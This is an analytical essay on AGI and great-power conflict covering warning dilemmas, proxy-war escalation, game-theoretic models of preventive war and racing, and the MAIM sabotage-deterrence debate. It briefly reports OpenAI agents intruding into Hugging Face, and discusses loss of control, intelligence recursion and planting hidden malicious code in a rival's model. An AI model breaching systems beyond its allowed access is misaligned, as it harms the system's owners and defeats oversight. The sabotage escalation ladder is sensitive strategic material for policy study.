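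### The dilemma of warning leaders

People who expect AGI to transform world power have good reason to tell governments, which would otherwise be unprepared for accidents, theft and unemployment. But the claim that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone is also an argument for attacking whoever is about to build it. This claim can do harm even if the government that hears it is peaceful, because its rival hears it too and may expect to be attacked.

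There is a precedent from 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning was reasonable given what anyone involved could have known then, and it helped to start the American nuclear programme. Germany never came close to a bomb, but the Allies did not learn this until late in the war. By then the programme no longer depended on the German threat, and the United States used the bombs it produced against Japan.

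Saying less about AGI would not solve the problem, because a government that discovered the stakes suddenly during a crisis might react worse than one that had considered them for years. Advisers can instead distinguish the danger of losing control of AI, which both rivals share, from the prediction that one side will gain permanent dominance, which gives the weaker side a reason to act soon. An adviser who believes the prediction can still explain how uncertain it is and why an attack would probably fail.

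Another response is to make the rival's success less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. A state that expects to survive whatever its rival builds has less reason to strike first. But some of the preparations, such as better missile defences, could alarm the rival.

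According to Mueller's paper for Perry World House, a state can avert a preventive strike in three broad ways. It can threaten to retaliate, protect its AI facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, or reassure its rival through transparency and shared technology. It is hard to threaten retaliation for covert sabotage or assassination, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Protection and reassurance can also conflict, since hidden data centres are harder to inspect.

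### Whether a faster race would be safer

The Perry World House collection contains conflicting views about where the danger comes from. Kreps blames the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She therefore argues that a faster and more transparent race could steady the rivalry, because states would sooner form consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. AGI itself might then help them predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

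Kreps's argument requires the race to become more open as it speeds up, but a company or government that is racing has more to lose by revealing its progress. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely even after AGI arrives. Speed also worsens the commitment problem because a rapid shift in power leaves less time to negotiate new terms, a result formalized in mathematical models. Kreps's argument is most persuasive if both states reach AGI at nearly the same time and can see that they have.

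Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He says this is already visible in the commercial sector and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and to make cyber warfare and the development of biological weapons much easier. He also shares Mueller's worry that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is consistent with his warning about security, but it does not show that haste was the cause.

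Fearon disputes an assumption behind many of these fears. He argues that AGI will not make possible a "splendid first strike", which would destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal that the enemy could not retaliate, or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Either would require an enormously complex operation that no state could test realistically. The other side could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

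Fearon's argument applies to an adversary that has arranged its forces well. A small arsenal at a few known bases would be easier to destroy, with or without AGI. He is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine social cohesion through mass subversion. His argument also bears on the dilemma of warning leaders, because knowing that a disarming strike will not work can calm a crisis only if both governments know it and each knows that the other does.

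Vaynman and Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, doubt that traditional arms control can help. Civilian and military AI often do the same things in the same way, so inspectors could verify a limit only by examining a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. The proposal would make surprises less likely, but a state that valued surprise would have reason to leave its best military systems unmarked.

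### Smaller wars as a route to a larger one

Almost all of this work concerns a direct contest between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider conflicts other than great-power war, such as civil wars and proxy wars. They ask whether these could be as important a source of catastrophe as great-power war, to within a factor of ten. They do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they can show only that the question deserves attention.

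They describe direct escalation as a chain of events:

The risk that smaller wars escalate into war between great powers is the product of four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of those that leaders fail to defuse.

They give no numerical estimates for these terms. Suppose, for illustration, that ten smaller wars begin each year, one in ten draws in rival great powers, one in ten of those moves towards a direct clash, and leaders defuse 95% of those crises. The result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 great-power wars per year, or one every 200 years on average. If AI reduced the share of crises that leaders defuse from 95% to 90%, the risk would double, as it would if twice as many smaller wars began each year.

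AI could cause such a decline in proxy wars, the first of their three pathways. During the Cold War, patrons could deny involvement, restrain their clients and take hours over a decision. Autonomous systems and faster decisions make all three harder. Kempkey and colleagues consider the pathway "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of great-power war, and they name the South China Sea, Sudan, and India and Pakistan as dangerous cases. Their claim that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time is doubtful, because in the two countries' 1971 war the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China leaned towards Pakistan.

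They also say that no Cold War proxy conflict became a great-power war, and credit this to crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. That depends on which states count as great powers. The war between North and South Korea that began in 1950 drew American and Chinese troops into three years of fighting each other. If China was a great power at the time, the Korean War is a clear example of a proxy conflict becoming a great-power war without AI.

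Smaller wars can also damage the wider strategic environment. States in the Sahel and the South Caucasus are changing patrons, and disinformation makes it harder for governments to trust what they hear in a crisis. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues think such wars will probably destabilise relations between great powers more and more. The extent depends on whether verification methods and stabilising institutions keep up.

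The remaining pathway is the use of smaller wars to test military AI. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn, and capabilities tested in battle are spreading. The authors think this will probably accelerate military competition in AI, but they are less sure that it makes great-power war more likely, since tests might favour defence over attack. Skills spread as well as machines. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though the authors note that only human skill, not knowledge of AI, has passed between conflict zones so far.

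They conclude that more proxy wars would probably raise the chance of great-power war as AI advances. They take their vocabulary from British intelligence analysts, for whom "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 75%. The scale does not include "somewhat likely", the term they use in their judgement about proxy wars, so that judgement has no clear numerical meaning. They also warn that their probabilities concern the direction of a change, not its size, so a 70% chance that the risk rises is compatible with a rise too small to notice. Every pathway assumes that smaller states and armed groups get access to sufficiently capable AI.

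### What a historical analogy can establish

The atomic bomb is the usual comparison for AGI because it forced strategists to rethink the purpose of armed forces. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites Bernard Brodie's 1946 conclusion that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. But many forecasts assume that AGI could copy itself, design its successor and run a factory, none of which a bomb can do. No past technology could do all three, so strategists cannot infer from history how much power AGI would give its owner.

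History is more useful as evidence of how leaders behave when they expect a rival to grow stronger. American leaders could have attacked the Soviet Union in the 1940s and China in the 1960s, when each was acquiring nuclear weapons, but chose not to. These cases refute the idea that a commitment problem always leads to war, but they do not show that the risk is small. Even if ten leaders had faced such a choice, each with a one-in-four chance of attacking, there would be about a 6% chance that none attacked.

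Why leaders held back matters more than how often they did. They held back partly because they expected deterrence to keep working after their rival got the bomb. If Fearon is right that AGI leaves nuclear retaliation intact, the same reason for restraint applies, and the record is encouraging. But if AGI could disarm a nuclear power, the cases differ in the most important respect, and the restraint of 1964 offers little guidance.

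## Mathematical models of racing and preventive attack

American officials let China build its bomb in 1964 because they expected a future they could tolerate. Modellers can calculate how bad the expected future must be for a government to prefer attacking to waiting. They write down what each government can do and how much it values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no government can do better by changing only its own. The result follows logically from these assumptions, so if it is wrong about the real world, at least one assumption is wrong.

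### From bargaining to preventive war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* notes that if sensible leaders never had reason to fight, war would be the fault of human nature or the defects of particular states. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) builds on Fearon's work and starts from a simple bargain over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1, and a dissatisfied state has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of that value. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to that state and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to its opponent. The opponent can offer 0.48 and keep 0.52, gaining the 0.2 that the war would have destroyed. If the dissatisfied state's chance of winning were 90%, it would get a better offer, but the opponent would still gain 0.2 by avoiding war.

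Taken alone, this bargain implies that a state with full knowledge of its enemy would always rather make concessions than fight. Powell thinks that gives a strange account of some wars. In 1939 Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. Civil wars can also last for years after each side has learned how strong the other is.

The bargain changes when the states must divide something repeatedly while the balance of power shifts. A weak but rising state has to promise its stronger rival a stream of concessions worth at least what the rival could seize now. Powell shows that if the shift is large and rapid enough, the rising state is certain to want to break this promise once it has grown strong. The rival foresees this and uses its power before losing it.

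Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive war, where striking first improves a state's odds and neither side can credibly promise to hold back. He also finds it in disputes over things that affect future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Taiwan's chip factories could be a modern case, since whoever controls them has a better chance of building advanced AI. Powell argues that even a dispute over something indivisible is a commitment problem, because the two states could draw lots for it but the loser might fight anyway.

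### A worked example

The numbers in this example are this reference's own and describe no actual pair of states. Two states divide a good worth 1 in each period, and both value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. Owning the whole good for ever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One state fears that its rival will gain advanced AI. If it fights now, it wins the good for ever with probability 0.6. If it fights after the rival succeeds, it wins with probability 0.2. War reduces its payoff by c in either case. It believes the rival will succeed before the next period with probability q.

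War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − c, or 6 − c, and war after the rival's success is worth 2 − c. To keep the peace, the rival can offer at most the whole good for the present period, which is worth 1. In later periods it will pay only what it must to avoid a war, whatever it has promised. Peace is therefore worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × max(0, 6 − c) + q × max(0, 2 − c)]

The "max" terms appear because a state that would lose by fighting can give in and get nothing. Attacking is the better choice when 6 − c is greater than the whole expression. If c = 1, war is worth 5 and peace is worth at most 5.5 − 3.6q, so attacking is better once q exceeds 0.5/3.6, or about 14%.

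| Cost of war (c) | Believed chance of the rival's success above which an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 14% |
| 2 | about 17% |
| 3 | about 26% |
| 4 | about 44% |
| 5 or more | never |

At a cost of 5, war is worth only 1 to the attacker, and the rival can match that immediately by giving up the good for one period. Below that cost, the attacker may strike even if it thinks the rival is unlikely to succeed. It attacks when the rival's chance of success is 14% because the loss would be permanent, while the rival can compensate it for one period at most.

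The size and speed of the shift matter as much as its probability. Suppose that c is 1 and the rival's AI would reduce the other state's chance of winning to 0.4 instead of 0.2. An attack is then worthwhile only if the rival's probability of success is above about 28%. If the chance of winning would fall only to 0.55, an attack is never worthwhile, even if the rival is certain to succeed. An attack is also not worthwhile if the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 comes in eight equal steps, one per period, because at each step the rival can compensate the other state for the next small loss. Burdette and Demelash's point about slow shifts in power rests on this arithmetic.

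Most importantly, the example assumes that the attack stops the programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises the possibility that it fails. Suppose the programme has an even chance of surviving and delivering advanced AI during the war, in which case the attacker would have only its later 0.2 chance of winning. The attacker's overall chance of winning then drops to 0.4. With c = 1, the threshold rises from 14% to about 39%, and an attack is never worthwhile once c reaches 3. A government that overrates its bombers and hackers will therefore attack in some situations where a better-informed one would wait.

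The example also assumes that the rival can offer nothing lasting. But the rival could hand over a copy of its finished model, which it could not take back. This could solve the commitment problem in a way that promising money or territory does not, if the rival were willing to give up its lead.

The model also omits the cost of arming and the effect of nuclear weapons. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state fights because deterring its enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If arming costs the worried state 0.2 in the present period, the threshold at c = 1 falls from 14% to about 8%. Nuclear weapons raise the threshold by increasing c. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would leave nuclear retaliation intact. If so, c for a war between nuclear powers could be far above 5, and the model predicts no deliberate attack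 as long as the attacker expects the war to become nuclear. If the attacker expected a limited strike to stay limited, its c would be much smaller.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war. It attributes this risk mainly to commitment problems, but also to secrecy about strength and resolve. These two causes make each other worse. A rival close to success has a strong incentive to claim that it is years away, so a rival that really is years away will not be believed when it says so, and q stays high.

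### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

A government can also respond to a rival's programme by speeding up its own. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models that choice. Two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A. The other receives B, the benefit of using AGI that someone else built. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half.

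If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss, k, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers. The table shows one country's expected payoff, using illustrative values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3.

| | Rival at baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Own baseline pace** | 70 | 58 − k |
| **Own acceleration** | 82 − k | 70 − k |

If k is below 12, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both end up with 70 − k, although they would have had 70 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. If k is above 12, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. In general, the threshold for k is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the extra value a country expects from being the only one to accelerate.

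In this example, the winner gets 60 more than the loser, but a shared cost of just over 12 is enough to make restraint stable. Abraham and colleagues' plain-language conclusion compares the cost with the whole first-mover advantage, which makes restraint look harder to sustain than it is in their model. Theft and copying would make restraint even easier, because if the losing country could reproduce AGI within a few months, B would be close to A and there would be little to gain from winning the race.

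Even so, the prospect of great shared harm does not guarantee restraint, because mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 70 − k if it also accelerates and 58 − k if it holds back, so it does better to accelerate however large k is. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country does as much harm as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If a second racer added more than 12 to the harm, a country would do better to hold back when its rival accelerated.

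The model also assumes that the two governments agree about the prize and the danger, but American and Chinese leaders may not. Suppose Washington sees a dilemma and always accelerates, while Beijing sees only a small advantage in being first. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but if it expects Washington to accelerate, even that small advantage is enough to make it follow. On these assumptions, one government that believes in a decisive prize can start a race even if the other sees little advantage in being first.

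### When the game repeats

Because governments revise their plans as AI develops, a second version of the model lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI.

To see how this changes the incentives, suppose k is 10 and the other numbers above stay the same, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In every round before AGI, two restrained countries earn 3 each, and two accelerating ones earn 1 each. A country that accelerates alone earns 4, and its restrained rival earns nothing. AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If both countries hold back throughout, each can expect 97 in total. A country that accelerates can expect 108 if its rival never responds, so restraint fails.

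An agreement on restraint succeeds if each country will respond to cheating by accelerating permanently, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A country that cheats has an advantage for one round, then faces a racing rival until AGI arrives, so its expected payoff is only about 73. But if AGI has a 90% chance of arriving each round, cheating has a higher expected payoff than restraint (71.2 versus 70.3), because there will probably be no later round in which to punish it. With these payoffs, an agreement that works while AGI is distant breaks down when both sides think AGI is about to arrive.

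The threat also depends on detecting cheating. Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify what a rival is doing, and verification is the weak point of the treaty in RAND's story The Corked Bottle. Under a grim trigger, even one mistaken accusation ends restraint permanently.

### Adding weapons and strikes

The race model does not give states the option to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds this option in a sequence of games between the United States and China. In the first game, which is played once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to keep rivals from racing, whereas in Root's game both states carry out the sabotage and end up poorer than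 if they had cooperated.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, followed by repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the rivalry less stable. Wonder weapons make coming second worse, and the option to strike gives a country that cannot catch up another way to avoid losing. Root calls such strikes pre-emptive, but one aimed at stopping a rival's breakthrough would be preventive.

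Repeated play is the surprising item on that list, since repetition can make restraint possible in Abraham and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible because repetition supports cooperation when a country that cheats today will be punished later, and a weapon that disarms the victim leaves it unable to retaliate. Each further round then gives the rival another chance to make the breakthrough.

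The last game adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to others. These could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result through their shared cost, although the countries in their model choose between different actions. In both models, a common danger can lead rivals to show restraint, partly because neither country can escape it by winning. A government convinced that it alone could control AGI would think that it could escape the danger by winning.

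### Robots and the decision to fight

All of these games concern the development of AGI. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) deals with a narrower technology, autonomous weapons, and with a confrontation between major powers over a third country. Its author submitted it as a doctoral dissertation in August 2023, and RAND published it in July 2026. The game-theoretic model yields three ways in which better autonomous weapons could make war more likely:

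- they improve the attacker's prospects of success;
- they reduce the economic cost of fighting;
- they increase the political benefits of fighting.

None of the three effects is guaranteed, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force. But even a modest fall in costs could matter to a state already considering an attack. In the worked example, lowering c from 4 to 3 cuts the threshold from 44% to 26%. Better prospects of success are less clearly dangerous. In Powell's simple bargain, a stronger challenger gets a larger offer and does not fight, provided both sides can see how much stronger it has become. New weapons are a problem for this bargain because nobody knows how well they work until they are used in a war.

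The dissertation advises the United States to develop technology that improves its chance of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, rather than technology that lowers the economic cost of fighting. This is meant to make American promises to defend other countries more believable. But a competitor may not be able to tell whether the technology is for defence or attack, since the ability to send forces quickly is useful for both.

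Another study by the same author, on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on support. Moral arguments had the most influence. This counts against the idea that the public will back a war more readily because machines do the fighting, at least in one country and one scenario. But the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. The study also provides little evidence of how a leader would respond if war caused smaller losses, particularly a leader who does not depend on public approval.

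### Which results depend on the numbers

The percentages in the worked example are sensitive to its assumptions. If the states valued the next period at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the threshold would fall from 14% to about 6%, because the future at stake would be worth more relative to what the rival could concede now. No intelligence agency can estimate a rival's chance of building AGI precisely enough to tell 6% from 14%. But with either value, greater losses from war make an attack less attractive, while a larger or faster shift in power makes it more attractive.

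In the race model, the shared harm makes racing stable at any level of danger, but whether restraint can also be stable depends on the payoffs. Similarly, Root's mutual sabotage requires that sabotage benefit the country that carries it out. If sabotage usually failed, or if the victim could always identify the culprit and retaliate, cooperation might survive even in a single round.

Studying the race and the attack separately also leaves out how one affects the other. A country that accelerates raises its rival's estimate of q. If that estimate rises from 10% to 20% while c is 1, the rival crosses the threshold for a preventive attack. Abraham and colleagues include great-power conflict in the shared cost, but as a fixed amount, so a country in their model cannot reduce its own risk of being attacked by slowing down a little.

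The models have to make assumptions about what governments believe and how much risk they will accept. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game with human players rather than a game-theoretic model, with which RAND has begun to examine those assumptions. RAND uses it to study when competitors in the AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival down, how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

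RAND rightly calls what it learned from the early plays "initial observations and hypotheses". Players can reveal a motive or an option that a modeller left out, but a few sessions cannot show how often real governments would attack. The designers' choices about what each side knows and can do also shape the outcome, much as payoffs shape a model's equilibrium.

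## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

The most widely discussed case for threatening sabotage is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google.

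The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threats of sabotage mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. It describes an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

### The argument in four premises

1. A state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence. A rival that controlled the result could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone, itself included.
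2. A state can see the bid coming, because the work needs huge data centres and the companies doing it are easy to spy on.
3. A state can disable the project far more easily than its owner can protect it.
4. Each state therefore expects its rivals to ruin any bid for dominance before it succeeds, so neither makes one.

The claims about spying and damage depend on how companies build AI today. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging service Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. Nothing can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit its staff, hack it or sabotage its construction.

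Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already approaching this stand-off, and they want governments to preserve it until states can develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision. They deny that they advocate attacks, and compare their work with Cold War analysis of MAD, but they advise states to develop more ways of hacking AI projects. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the argument published in TIME, adds that MAIM will work only if the United States makes clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects.

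### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on a ladder, so that a rival can recognise each step as a warning of the next. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney adds covert physical sabotage, the assassination of researchers and the use of nuclear weapons. The table lists most of the steps from both sources, with rough judgements of their repair times and risks.

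| Action | Can the attacker deny it? | Time to repair | Deaths | Risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Usually | Nothing to repair | None | Very low |
| Secretly corrupting training or making chips fail | Often | Days to months | None | Low |
| Hiring criminals to cut cables or damage power connections | Sometimes | Days to months | Few | Low |
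| Openly hacking data centres or their power plants | Partly | Weeks, or years if large transformers burn out | Few, unless a city loses power | Uncertain |
| Bombing data centres | No | Months to years | Staff and neighbours | High |
| Exploding nuclear weapons high above the country | No | Years | Many, indirectly | Nuclear weapons already used |

Cyberattacks offer the best chance of sabotaging a rival's AI programme without starting a war. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so a corrupted run can look like an ordinary failure. But once the developer finds the fault, it can usually start again from a saved copy. Delaney suggests that China could do longer-lasting damage by planting hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claiming to have done so, because the United States might then not trust the model with military work.

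A cyberattack can lead to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. An attack on a data centre's power plant is more likely to be that damaging if the plant also supplies homes and hospitals. This is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built in remote places.

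Physical attacks on land can also be deniable, unless police catch a saboteur who reveals who was responsible. Missile attacks are not deniable. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that could hit the American mainland and that the United States would know were not nuclear. American leaders might therefore have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed, without knowing whether they were nuclear. A high-altitude nuclear explosion would damage electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set AI development back by years, but they would be an act of nuclear war against the whole population.

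Victims can therefore usually repair the damage from attacks that are easy to deny, while attacks that do lasting damage tend to be obvious and deadly. Malicious code that the victim can never be sure of removing may be the main exception.

### Whether states would be afraid enough

MAIM is based on the assumption that a lead in AI could become overwhelming. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons why it might not: progress may stay gradual enough for the second-placed country to keep up, China could steal the leading model, and nuclear forces could survive whatever the leader invents. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a huge gap in ability. They add that a state cannot base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this.

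*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three views that show how widely experts disagree. Under the dominance doctrine, the first state with sufficiently advanced AI can easily defeat all the others. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and nobody wins. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but gives no state the power to overcome everyone else. A government that held the replacement doctrine would have little reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data centre.

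A government might also fail to notice the danger in time. The critics Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that states have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare attacks as part of their ordinary work. Their answer is convincing for espionage and preparing cyberattacks, but bombing a rival's data centre requires a head of government who believes national survival depends on it.

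*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr, says that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to believe so far that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage in AI. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect to fall decisively behind soon. If Mazarr is right, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking AI dominance, does not yet describe how either state makes decisions.

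### What a rival can see

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney think a state could exploit this by advancing so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that red lines need not be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

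The comparison is only partly helpful, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion is a change in who does the research inside a company and would be harder to see. AI already does a growing share of that work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a recursion may not begin on any particular day.

MAIM also depends on how fast a recursion would be. Abecassis argues that it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM needs a moderate speed, because China will not see progress in time if it is too fast, and the United States may never gain a lead worth attacking if it is too slow.

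Algorithmic progress is harder to observe than the construction of data centres. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) accepts that spies should count chips and data centres, but warns that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

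A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. Because missing a breakthrough could be fatal, each side has a reason to attack on weak evidence and knows that the other does too.

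Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce such errors. An AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model, without revealing trade secrets. AI Frontiers objects that these inspectors do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on verification as early but promising. They also argue that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence. A state without good intelligence would indeed be afraid under any policy, but a policy of sabotage makes its mistakes more dangerous because the state will act on them.

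Spying on a rival's AI programme can provoke the rival, because a spy who can see how a model works can often copy it. One defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model as arguably a form of sabotage, since theft narrows the gap between states. The state being spied on would then have good reason to treat every spy as an attacker, hide its data centres and spread false reports that it was behind.

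### What an attack would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training to another site or divide the work among many places. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument relies on these measures being expensive. In his own analysis, Delaney agrees that AI computing is now very concentrated, and that protecting it might take long enough for China to catch up. An attack, or the time spent defending against one, could therefore help China catch up without ending the American programme.

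The attacker's advantage may not last. If training comes to need fewer chips, or works well across scattered sites, an attacker will have more sites to find and destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The agreement would have to hold just when fortifying became cheap enough to tempt states to break it.

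Remaining open to sabotage also weakens a state's own security. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, because it would let rivals observe the state's AI programme and make cyberattacks more effective. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists but not the best efforts of the most capable states. It is hard to keep security between those two levels, especially if AI gives smaller groups the hacking skills that only states have now.

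### Whether the threat would restrain anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would work. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that stopping a programme would impose "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Suppose that a programme is worth 100 to its owner and that sabotage would succeed 70% of the time. Continuing is then worth 30 on average, compared with nothing for stopping.

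Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state could threaten sabotage only over especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and leave ordinary AI alone. In the example, suppose ordinary AI is worth 50 and sabotage would destroy it too. A state that gives up the recursion keeps 50, which is better than 30. This is a good answer, but it works only if the threatening state can tell a recursion from ordinary research and would spare a state that complied.

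They also say that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Mazarr thinks the threat might instead make a state hurry, because it could prevent the strike by reaching superintelligence first. The RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other so intensely that misunderstandings would become likely.

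The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. The commentary calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments grasp the stakes. For now, training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, so a state that bombed a rival's data centre to stop it would have trouble persuading others that it was defending itself.

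Delaney estimates probabilities for a case in which the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. It would be about 51% if each figure were 80%, and about 13% if each were 50%.

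Delaney's calculation counts MAIM as working only if China carries out damaging attacks, but a perfect deterrent would never need to be used. He does say that the United States might choose not to race if it expected to be sabotaged and then to back down, but his 25% leaves out that outcome. The estimate is also of little use for judging what would happen if the United States refused to back down, which is the case that could lead to war.

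Wildeford and Delaney write that such a refusal could involve the United States promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI programme, fortifying its data centres and concealing its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work:

- a clear red line;
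- visible attacks;
- a known attacker;
- forces that survive to retaliate;
- retaliation that almost certainly succeeds;
- weapons that stay under human control;
- a shared understanding of all this.

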